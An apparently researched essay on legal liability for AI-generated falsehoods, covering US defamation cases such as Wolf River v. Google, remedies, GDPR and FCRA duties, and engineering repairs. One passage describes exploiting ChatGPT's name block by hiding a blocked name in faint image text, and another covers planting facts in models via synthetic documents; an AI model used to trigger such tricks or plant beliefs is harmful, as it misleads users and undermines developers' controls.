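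In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output was speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She found that the defendants had not explained why a language model's words should count as speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in it. Libel claims usually concern the expression. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on these questions.

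If courts decided that AI output is not protected speech, *Sullivan* and *Gertz* would no longer limit claims over it, and a state could bring back the pre-1964 rule and hold AI companies liable without fault, even when the plaintiff is a politician. States would first have to change their own negligence rules. Neither Starbuck nor Keene appears to have asked for this, and both cases have so far proceeded on the assumption that *Sullivan* applies.

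The better argument for protection is based on users' interests. The justices in *Sullivan* feared that the threat of damages would silence true criticism, and a company facing large awards could easily set its assistant to say nothing bad about anyone. The homeowner would then lose an accurate warning about Calder Exteriors. But a developer can automatically check far more claims than a pamphleteer could, and can spread the cost over millions of users. These differences may justify a stricter duty to check claims while keeping some constitutional protection.

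Section 230 protects companies only when someone else created the information. A company that argues in one court that its assistant's output is the company's own expression will therefore find it hard to claim that protection in another.

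## How is the harm proved, and what can put it right?

A claimant who can show that an AI company was at fault must still prove that someone else read the false answer and, in most American cases, that it caused damage. Compensation pays for work already lost, but Calder Roofing also needs the assistant to stop telling homeowners about a fraud conviction that never happened. The AI company cannot simply delete the sentence, because the assistant writes it anew each time.

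### An answer with no public copy

Someone libelled by a newspaper can show the judge a copy, and American courts generally presume that somebody read an article in a paper with a normal circulation. But an assistant's answers vary from one user to the next, and no library keeps them. Mark Walters and the journalist who had received an assistant's accusation against him could not reproduce it a day later.

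Claimants therefore depend on readers who come forward, ideally with a screenshot, and are willing to testify. A screenshot that Calder's owner takes herself shows what the assistant can write, but it doesn't prove publication. American courts often refuse to count a reader whom the claimant sent to obtain the libel.

Repeated testing can help. Suppose Calder's lawyer asks whether the firm is a scam in 200 fresh sessions, and 10 answers mention the invented conviction, a rate of 5%. If the company's records show that 400 real users asked the same question in that period, about 20 of them probably read the accusation. The chance that none did is

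(1 − 0.05)^400

or roughly one in 800 million. Even if the true rate were only 2%, the chance would be about one in 3,000. No American court appears to have decided an AI libel case on figures like these, and the company would object that the tests used a later version of the model or questions that real customers don't ask. But Calder would only have to show that publication was more likely than not.

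Robby Starbuck has much weaker evidence so far that people read the statements. Apart from the two unnamed people and the AI's own count of its users, he relies on a general allegation that his children and colleagues received false statements from Google's AI. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let him proceed, partly because requiring more detail would force claimants to investigate before they had any right to the company's records. She added that he might later find it hard to prove who had received the statements.

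### Who holds the logs

The company that runs an AI assistant normally has the only full record of what the assistant wrote and to whom. If a home-repair app pays to use an AI laboratory's model, the app's owner may keep the conversations while the laboratory keeps its own copy for a short time. OpenAI, for instance, has by default kept its business customers' traffic for up to 30 days.

Calder's lawyer should therefore write to both companies quickly and ask them to preserve every answer that names the firm. An American company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. Once Calder has sued, it can use discovery, the stage at which each side hands over relevant documents. A request for answers containing "convicted of fraud" would miss every paraphrase, so Calder should ask for every answer that names it and sort them afterwards.

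The company will object that its users' conversations are private. A magistrate judge dealt with a similar objection in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and in November to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Anonymous logs would be enough to prove that strangers read the accusation against Calder, but not that any of them hired another roofer because of it.

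English and Canadian courts can sometimes order a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose information before a suit begins. German procedure gives claimants much less access to an opponent's files. The Munich publisher did not need Google's logs because it wanted only an order to stop, and its copies of two dated overviews were enough for that.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

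The best-documented losses so far are those of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm whose legal name is LTL LED, LLC. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers told them that Google search results described a lawsuit by the state attorney general against the firm over deceptive sales practices, and a settlement. The state had never sued Wolf River.

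The firm sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint, filed with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), quotes six AI Overviews, the earliest of which the firm's employees found in September 2024. All six connected the firm with a suit by the attorney general, but the details varied. One dated the suit to 2022 and another to March 2024. One described the case as ongoing, while another implied that it had ended in consent judgments that returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the firm's name.

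The attorney general did sue a group of solar companies in April 2022 and four solar lenders in March 2024, but Wolf River was not among them and does not lend money. Two of the pages that the overviews cited, the attorney general's 2022 announcement and a radio station's report on it, never mention the firm. The third source was a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden fees. In its complaint, Wolf River alleges only that this article never describes it as a defendant in such a suit, so the article may name the firm for some other reason. If it does, that could explain how Google's software connected the lawsuits to Wolf River.

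The claim spread beyond Google. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and a few days later someone who had just interviewed for a job there replied that these were "major red flags". Wolf River alleges that competitors repeated the claim to customers. One overview had advised readers who felt misled to contact the attorney general's office, and the firm says several customers did so.

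It lists these losses from nine days in March 2025:

| Date | What the customer did | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ended a contract, citing lawsuits that appeared on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Rejected a proposal after reading online about the supposed suit | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Ended a contract although the chief executive had explained that the claims were false | $150,000 |
| 11 March | A non-profit ended a solar project and a lighting project, citing "several lawsuits" | $147,400 and $26,644 |

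These come to about $390,000, but Wolf River claims far more. A letter served with the complaint put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the firm estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

Wolf River will need evidence to account for that gap. Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024, so the $24.7 million would have to come from less than eight months of sales, and the cancellations in the table all happened in 2025. The table also lists prices, but a court would normally award lost profit. If Wolf River keeps 20% of each price after paying for panels and labour, losing the listed deals cost it about $78,000. The rest of the claim depends on customers who saw an overview and never called. An economist could estimate how many there were by comparing the firm's sales before and after the overviews appeared with those of similar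 Minnesota installers. The economist would also have to separate Google's effect from that of interest rates or the *Star Tribune* article.

Because of the $24.7 million figure, Google has already lost its attempt to have the case heard in federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Minnesota's rules do not let a complaint name a sum above $50,000, so Google could argue at first that it did not know the case qualified. But the letter arrived with the complaint on 14 March, and Google did not move the case to federal court until 9 June, well past the 30-day limit. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts on 9 January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). Large companies usually prefer federal courts, partly because they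 fear that local juries will favour local firms and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

No later ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026, so no court has yet decided whether Google was at fault or how much Wolf River lost.

### Harm that a jury may presume

Reputational harm is hard to prove because customers who go elsewhere seldom explain why. The common law therefore let juries presume harm from written libels and from the most serious spoken accusations. For such statements, which lawyers call defamatory per se, a jury could award a substantial sum without evidence of lost customers.

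The U.S. Supreme Court restricted presumed and punitive damages in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*. If the statement concerns a public matter, even a private claimant must prove actual malice to get them. Without actual malice, the claimant recovers only for proven harm.

*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) relaxed the rule for private matters, in a case with facts similar to Calder's. A credit-reporting firm told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A former Greenmoss employee had actually filed the petition, and a 17-year-old whom the firm paid to review court papers had mistakenly attributed it to the contractor. The jury awarded $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice, because a confidential credit report to a handful of businesses was not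 speech on a matter of public concern.

An assistant's private reply to one homeowner about one roofer resembles that credit report. Calder could therefore argue that a jury may presume its losses, although an overview shown to everyone who types its name is more like a newspaper. Wolf River will find the argument harder, since a state lawsuit over consumer fraud is plainly a public matter, and Minnesota's highest court held in 2019 that presumed damages in such cases require actual malice. The cancelled contracts are therefore very important, because with them Wolf River can recover something by proving negligence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company has evidence of lost business and appears not to be a public figure. Walters, who had conceded that he suffered no harm, had neither advantage.

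Public figures must prove actual malice anyway, and once they do, the Constitution allows a jury to presume harm, though state law might still prevent it. Google argued that Starbuck's claim should follow the law of Tennessee, where he lives, and that Tennessee requires facts showing damage. The harm he describes is mostly fear. He says police arrested someone for threatening to kill him and the FBI is investigating other death threats. Starbuck is a well-known campaigner with many opponents, so it will be difficult to trace any of those threats to an answer from Google's AI.

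Some harm does not fit defamation law. When an assistant invents a newspaper article to support an accusation, it also harms the newspaper. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* have brought trademark claims over such false attributions.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, knew who had read the false answer about him. In December 2025 he said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a Mi'kmaq community north of Halifax, had confronted him with an AI Overview and cancelled one of his concerts. The overview falsely listed him on the national sex offender registry, with several convictions that included sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

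In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. Newswav's *Canadian musician sues Google* reports that the claim is split equally between general, aggravated and punitive damages. General damages cover the injury to his reputation, aggravated damages cover extra distress caused by the defendant's conduct, and punitive damages punish the defendant. One cancelled concert can account for only a small part of that sum. But in Canada's common-law provinces a libel claimant does not ordinarily have to prove fault or financial loss, so MacIsaac did not face the obstacles that Wolf River faces under *Gertz*. He also argued that the overview had a defective design and that Google was responsible for foreseeable repetition of its words.

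The court never considered any of this. MacIsaac filed a notice ending the case on 29 July 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The notice gives no reason, and neither he nor Google answered the reporter's questions. The parties may have settled, or he may have decided that the suit was not worth its cost.

### Battle v. Microsoft

Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who runs an education business as "The Aerospace Professor", had ample proof of what the software wrote. In 2023 he sued Microsoft in Maryland over a summary from its search engine, Bing. The summary described his career correctly and then, after a "however", added that Battle had received an eighteen-year prison sentence for plotting war against the United States. It had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, the man who received that sentence. Ordinary search results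 would have listed the two men separately, and a reader could have noticed that their first names are spelled differently.

Microsoft asked the federal court to enforce the arbitration clause in its services agreement, which Battle had accepted as a user of its products. In October 2024 the judge agreed and sent the dispute to a private arbitrator. An arbitrator can award damages, but the proceedings are usually confidential, each side gets less access to the other's records, and the decision does not bind any court. The case might otherwise have produced the first American ruling on conflation by an AI system.

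A company can use such a clause only against someone who accepted it. A roofer who has never opened an account probably hasn't accepted any terms. But people who hear that an assistant has accused them naturally open an account and ask it about themselves. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have also contained an arbitration clause. Calder's owner might do better to collect screenshots from her customers than to open an account herself.

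### What a court can order

American judges traditionally refused to forbid libels in advance, because they thought money was an adequate remedy and a ban on future speech was a prior restraint, the form of censorship the First Amendment most clearly prohibits. Many courts now allow a narrow order against repeating a particular statement after a trial has established that it is false. In 2007 the California Supreme Court approved such an order against a woman who kept accusing a neighbouring bar of crimes, provided it covered only statements the court had found defamatory. The Minnesota Supreme Court had upheld a similar order in 1984, which helps Wolf River.

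Texas has a different rule. Its supreme court held in 2014 that a judge may order someone to take down a web post that a court has found defamatory but may not forbid them to repeat the accusation. This would leave Calder almost without a remedy in Texas, because an assistant's false sentence is gone once the user closes the window, and any useful order has to cover sentences it has not yet written.

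An order must also be clear enough for the company to know what would break it. The possible wordings for Calder all have drawbacks:

| The order forbids the company to | Drawback |
|---|---|
| display the sentence "Calder Roofing lost its licence in 2022 after a fraud conviction" | The assistant will probably use different words next time |
| state or imply, in any words, that a court has convicted Calder of fraud | It becomes wrong if a court ever does convict Calder |
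| accuse Calder of dishonesty | It covers true reports and opinions that nobody has examined at trial |
| mention Calder | Customers lose the licence record and the address too |

The second wording is the best of these, provided the order lapses when the facts change. German courts similarly read an injunction to cover later statements with the same core meaning. Google could not safely repeat the statements that the Munich court banned with only a few words changed.

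Even under a clear order, a company whose filter stops 999 of every 1,000 repetitions will still break the order regularly if it has enough users. A judge could instead require specific work, such as installing a filter, running 500 test questions a month and reporting the failures, and punish the company for skipping the work but not for an occasional repetition. No American court appears to have issued an order like this against an AI company.

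Wolf River has also sued under the Minnesota Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which covers false statements of fact that disparage another firm's business. A claimant can get an injunction under the Act without proving lost money or an intent to deceive. Judge Bryan, who sent Wolf River's case back to state court, granted injunctive relief under the same law to the voting-technology company Smartmatic in its suit against Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow. Bloomberg Government's *Smartmatic Wins Defamation Ruling Against MyPillow's Lindell* reports that he left malice and damages for trial. The Act exempts publishers who spread deceptive material without knowing it is deceptive. Google may invoke that exemption, but it would have trouble claiming it still didn't know after Wolf River had served it with copies of the overviews.

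Finally, Wolf River wants a declaration that the statements are false or unlawful. It argues that online companies will not remove material without one.

### What engineers can repair

Blocking a name is the crudest repair. In December 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had falsely linked to sexual harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had wrongly described as a convicted criminal. The block reliably prevents the libel, but it also stops ChatGPT from saying anything true about that person or anyone who shares the name. The website Ars Technica described how someone could exploit this by hiding a blocked name in faint text in an image, so that ChatGPT would break off when asked about the image.

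Blocking answers about a person can also fail to stop a false claim. Meta's assistant had falsely placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot. By his account, the company responded by blocking answers about him, but the accusation came back through the voice feature. In April 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

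A search engine can take the milder step of leaving out the AI Overview for a particular query and showing only links. Google did this in January 2026 for some questions about liver blood tests after *The Guardian* reported misleading answers. The newspaper found that slightly different questions still produced overviews.

Blocking a reported claim is more precise, but the filter has to act on the meaning of each draft sentence. Someone who asks today whether Minnesota sued Wolf River should learn that it did not, that Google's overviews wrongly reported a suit, and that the firm is suing Google. A filter that only matched words would block that correction because it contains the same words as the libel.

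Errors that begin in the search step need a different fix. The software could accuse a firm only if the page it cites names that firm. This rule would have removed two sources in Wolf River's case, though perhaps not the *Star Tribune* article. But Wolf River's legal name is LTL LED, LLC, so the rule would also discard a genuine judgment against it under that name. One of the companies Minnesota did sue in 2022 had changed its name twice. Matching licence or company registration numbers would be more reliable, where a register exists and the page gives the number.

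The developer should also remove pages that only repeat the assistant's mistake, such as the Reddit post about Wolf River. Otherwise the assistant can cite that post in its next answer.

Changing the model itself is the most ambitious approach. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known editing method in 2022. When a model reads a name, it produces a list of numbers, k, and a grid of weights, W, turns this into another list that influences what the model writes about that name. The engineers work out the list v that would produce the correct statement and change the weights to

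W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, with uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the new weights by k gives exactly v, so the answer about Calder Roofing changes. For another name with the list k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times uᵀk′. The engineers choose u to make uᵀk′ small for most names. But "Calder Exteriors" probably produces a list much like Calder Roofing's, so an edit that clears the honest firm may also clear Calder Exteriors, which the attorney general did sue.

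Editing one fact in a model also often fails to change the facts that follow from it, as Roi Cohen and colleagues found when they tested editing methods in 2023. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A model edited to deny Calder's conviction might still name Calder when a user asks for roofers with criminal records.

Attempts to make models forget have had similar trouble. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several forgetting methods to a language model, then briefly retrained it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. It also recovered most of the others, reaching 88% of its original accuracy. The methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. Hiding a libel may be acceptable, since readers are harmed only by what the assistant displays, but later ordinary training could bring the accusation back.

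In more encouraging work from 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared ways of planting a new fact in a model. Prompts and direct edits to the weights produced superficial changes. Training the model on many artificial documents consistent with the fact often worked much better, and the planted fact then behaved largely like real knowledge. A developer could write hundreds of accurate documents about Calder's licence and dismissed lawsuit and train on them. But the cost would grow with the number of complaints, and a dishonest firm would want the same treatment.

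None of these changes to the model helps much with a pure fabrication. If the model made up Calder's conviction because it had no information about the firm, there is no stored claim to remove, and it may make up a bankruptcy next time. The developer has to make the model more likely to respond that it has no information. Editing also cannot fix a conflation that occurs when the model reads two web pages. Filters and better searches are the practical repairs for a single complaint, and changes in training are more useful for reducing the number of complaints.

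### Complaint channels

Most large AI companies have a feedback button and a form for legal or privacy complaints. Companies designed many of these forms for search results and social media, where people can give the address of the page they are complaining about. The web addresses in Wolf River's complaint record what somebody searched for, and the same address may produce a different overview tomorrow. A useful form would ask for the question and a copy of the answer instead.

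A complaint must also reach someone who can change the product, and the Munich publisher's complaints to Google apparently did not. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene alleges that the claim about a life sentence returned in June 2026, after Google had apologised to him in 2025. If so, either nobody repaired the system or a later update undid the repair. A company can guard against the second possibility by keeping a list of the questions that led to past complaints and asking them again whenever it changes the model.

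Defamation law sets no deadline or procedure for complaints and corrections, unlike the statutes on credit reports and personal data. It encourages them indirectly, because a complaint can later be evidence of fault, and in many American states a claimant who never asked for a correction cannot get punitive damages.

### Blocking on demand

Eugene Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal would give companies a stronger reason to respond, but it would also attract complaints from people who want to hide the truth. Calder Exteriors, which the attorney general is actually suing for keeping deposits, has more to gain from a block than Calder Roofing does. If the assistant stops mentioning the suit, the next homeowner may pay a deposit without knowing about it.

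In 1997 a federal appeals court cited this danger as a reason not to make online services liable for users' posts after receiving notice of them. Kenneth Zeran had complained to AOL about hoax advertisements that used his phone number to sell offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. The judges reasoned that a service receiving many notices would find it easier and safer to delete the posts than to investigate them. Volokh can reply that AOL carried somebody else's words, while an AI company produces the accusation itself and so has less claim to be excused from investigating. That is a reason for the company to pay for the investigation, but the company would still be tempted to skip it.

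Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints, 600 about false accusations and 400 about true ones. Blocking everything protects all 600 victims but hides 400 true warnings. If reviewers check each complaint and are right nine times in ten, they block 540 false accusations and hide 40 true warnings, leaving 60 victims without help. At $100 a complaint, the review costs $100,000, and the company gains little from it because a homeowner who never received a true warning is unlikely to know to complain.

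Volokh found dozens of forged court orders that people had sent to Google to have web pages removed. An AI company could expect forgeries too, so its staff would have to confirm documents with the court or agency that supposedly issued them.

Under copyright law, someone whose video disappears from a website after a complaint learns about it and can object. That safeguard is missing when an assistant withholds a claim, because no author exists to object and the user never finds out. Companies could compensate by publishing a list of blocked claims and the evidence for each, which would let journalists spot a fraudster's request. The list would have to describe the accusations carefully, or other assistants could retrieve libels from it.

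Claims should be blocked only when the evidence contradicts them. When the facts are in dispute, the assistant can report both the accusation and the denial. If Calder Exteriors complains, the assistant could tell the homeowner that the attorney general has sued the firm for taking deposits without starting work, that the firm denies the accusation, and that no court has decided the case yet.

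## What do data protection and credit-reporting law add?

Like defamation law, data protection and credit-reporting law bear on false answers about people, and both put duties on companies before anyone sues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to keep the personal data they use accurate and to correct mistakes. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 places similar duties on firms that sell reports about people to lenders, insurers and employers. Under either law, a person can get a mistake corrected without showing that the company knew about it or meant harm.

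Both laws protect only human beings. The Munich court refused to apply the GDPR to the publisher's claim for this reason, and the FCRA defines a consumer as an individual. Neither law therefore protects Calder Roofing if it is a company, though they might protect its owner. "Calder's owner pleaded guilty to stealing customers' deposits" is about a person, and if she lived in Europe she could demand its correction.

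### Accuracy under the GDPR

Personal data means any information, true or false, relating to an identifiable living person. Under Article 5, the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use the data) must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

Someone who finds a mistake can ask the company to correct it under Article 16 or, on certain grounds, to erase the data under Article 17. The company has a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, the person can go to court or complain free of charge to a national data protection authority. The authority can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

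Fault still matters for some of these remedies, though an authority can order a correction even if nobody was careless. The Court of Justice of the EU held in December 2023 that, in compensation claims, the law presumes the controller's fault, so the company has to prove it was not responsible. In another ruling that month, the court held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach.

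A person who brings a data protection claim doesn't have to prove that anyone else read the statement, which removes the hardest problem in many defamation claims over AI. But Article 17 of the GDPR does not require erasure where the data are necessary for freedom of expression and information. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a request by two people who wanted Google to stop listing articles that they said were false. It held that they had to supply evidence that the articles were manifestly inaccurate, but did not need a court judgment first. The court also held that Google did not have to investigate the facts itself. Because the case concerned links to other people's pages, a company whose own assistant wrote the accusation has a weaker argument for such a light duty.

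### The complaints against OpenAI

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in Trondheim in December 2020, had tried to kill the third, and had received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the gap between their ages is close to the one in the story. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* notes that it is unclear how the answer arose. The true details make the false story easier to believe, and Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

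In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. Holmen had first complained to OpenAI himself and received a standard reply. The complaint does not show that anyone else had seen the answer before he made it public, so an American defamation claim would probably have failed for lack of publication.

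The complaint argues that OpenAI violated Article 5 because the answer was false and OpenAI had to take every reasonable step to ensure accuracy. But a false answer does not by itself show that OpenAI missed a reasonable step. Evidence that a more cautious model would have declined to answer, as some models now usually do when they lack the facts, would fill this gap.

noyb also treats OpenAI's warning that its output may be inaccurate as an admission that it cannot comply. The judge in Mark Walters's case counted similar warnings as evidence of care. European regulators are closer to noyb's view. In May 2024 a taskforce of data protection authorities reported that warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's output as factually accurate.

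It is harder to say what OpenAI should correct. noyb wants the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. OpenAI said that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. ChatGPT can now search the web, and noyb accepts that this may make a repeat less likely. But noyb still maintained that the false information was in the system, according to Dawn (2025). The saved conversation was, but the model itself may never have stored a claim about murders if it made the story up while answering.

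Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, so people have rights only over a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, Holmen could object to the output but could not insist that OpenAI change the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, concluded that the answer depends on the model.

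noyb had raised the problem of correction in a simpler form in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian authority for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block the information, but only by blocking everything else about that person too. Almost anyone can check a date of birth, so a company that cannot correct one will have trouble arguing that the right to rectification works for harder cases.

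Neither complaint has produced a published decision that could settle these questions. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in an EU country deals mostly with that country's authority, and noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office, opened in September 2023, employed mainly sales staff and did not control the model. It accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator. According to noyb's case page, the Irish regulator became the lead authority anyway. The case was still pending twenty months after noyb filed it. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer a request but sets no comparable deadline for a regulator to finish a difficult case.

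### When a score is a decision

Credibility judgments can also be numbers. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it held about her and demanded that it erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

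Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can demand that a human review the decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman because it had not made the decision about her contract, and the lender could not have explained it because it had not calculated the score.

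A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that the company behind the assessment must explain in an understandable way which of her data it used and how, and that handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

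These rulings could apply to an AI company whose product rates tenants or job applicants for customers who mostly follow the rating. They fit an ordinary assistant less well. SCHUFA knows that lenders will use its scores to decide on loans, whereas a chatbot company usually doesn't know why someone is asking about a person. The court also ruled on a numerical probability, and has not decided whether the same rule covers a verbal judgment such as "I would not trust him with money".

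### What American law treats as a consumer report

The FCRA applies to consumer reports, which must come from a consumer reporting agency. This is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, to supply such reports to others. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. Someone must also use it, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose listed in the Act.

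The definition therefore covers much more than debts. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) recounts William Proxmire's Senate speech introducing the bill. He described a company that kept files on the drinking, adultery and reputation of 45 million people, based largely on talks with neighbours.

An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so one with sound procedures is not liable for an occasional mistake. A careless agency must pay for the harm it causes. If an agency breaks the Act wilfully, which includes recklessly, the consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury may add punitive damages.

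The Act's dispute procedure has six steps:

1. The consumer tells the agency that an item in their file is wrong or incomplete. The agency cannot charge for investigating.
2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute and the relevant evidence to whoever supplied the item, such as a bank.
3. The agency has 30 days to finish, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but it must tell the consumer and give reasons.
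4. It must correct or delete an item that is wrong, and also one that it cannot verify.
5. It sends the consumer the result in writing. It can put a deleted item back only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must then notify the consumer.
6. If the two still disagree, the consumer can add a short statement to the file. After a deletion, the consumer can also have the agency notify employers who received the report in the past two years and other recipients from the past six months.

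James Keene says that Google's AI Overviews revived an invented claim that he had received a life sentence, a year after he first complained. A rule like the one on restoring deleted items would help him. The rule on unverified items would also remove most fabrications, since nobody can verify an article that does not exist. But it also requires an agency to delete a true item if the supplier has lost the records or doesn't reply.

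In return, Congress shielded the industry from some lawsuits. A consumer who learns what a report contains through the Act's disclosures cannot sue the agency, its suppliers or the report's users for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over that information, unless the defendant supplied false information "with malice or willful intent to injure". Claims under the Act itself remain. A private person thus loses the ordinary libel claim, for which negligence would be enough, but gains the right to see the file, dispute it and sue if the agency's procedures were careless.

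### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ordered a credit report, which carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. A salesman told Ramirez the dealership would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought it instead.

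Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people whose files carried such alerts, and a jury awarded more than $60 million. An appeals court cut this to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the group could not sue in federal court.

Federal courts can hear a case only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury, and the majority compared the alerts with libels to decide who had. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 people to potential creditors. The majority found that their injury resembled the harm from a defamatory statement, even though the alert was worded only as a "potential match". The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the Court found no concrete injury, likening them to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. TransUnion's procedures had been equally careless for everyone, but the ruling in effect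 brought back defamation law's requirement of publication, which the accuracy duty does not mention.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that Congress had given each of these people a right and that TransUnion had violated it. He also pointed out that claimants might go to state courts, which the federal rule does not bind. State courts now differ on whether claimants need a concrete injury. A California appeals court ruled that FCRA claimants do not need one in state court, but Fliegel and Simons (2026) report in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* that the state's appeals courts disagree. In Illinois, by contrast, the law firm Duane Morris expects a ruling in a case about a shop receipt to keep claims without injury out of the state's courts.

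### The suit over Eightfold's scores

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two experienced project managers in California, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. Employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use its software to sort job applications. The software compares an applicant with the job and with people who have succeeded in similar jobs, then gives a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Kistler applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address containing Eightfold's name, and did not get an interview.

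Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the scores are consumer reports. They allege that Eightfold draws on LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources, trains its model on other employers' hiring records, and keeps applicants' data for later use. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert", which would count as personal characteristics. The two women do not identify a false statement about themselves, but they say they could not check for one because they never received the notices the Act requires.

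Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants have provided (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Polenberg, a Florida trial lawyer, makes the same argument in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He proposes that the court consider who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered the report and who controlled the system. He points out that a company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

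Polenberg's questions are good ones, but the answers may not favour Eightfold. If it really brings in outside data about applicants, it does more than a database seller. He also argues that the software produces output only when somebody activates it, and that the developer doesn't choose whom to assess. But a credit bureau, too, usually sends a report because a lender has asked for one. Eightfold's better argument is its factual claim that it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide.

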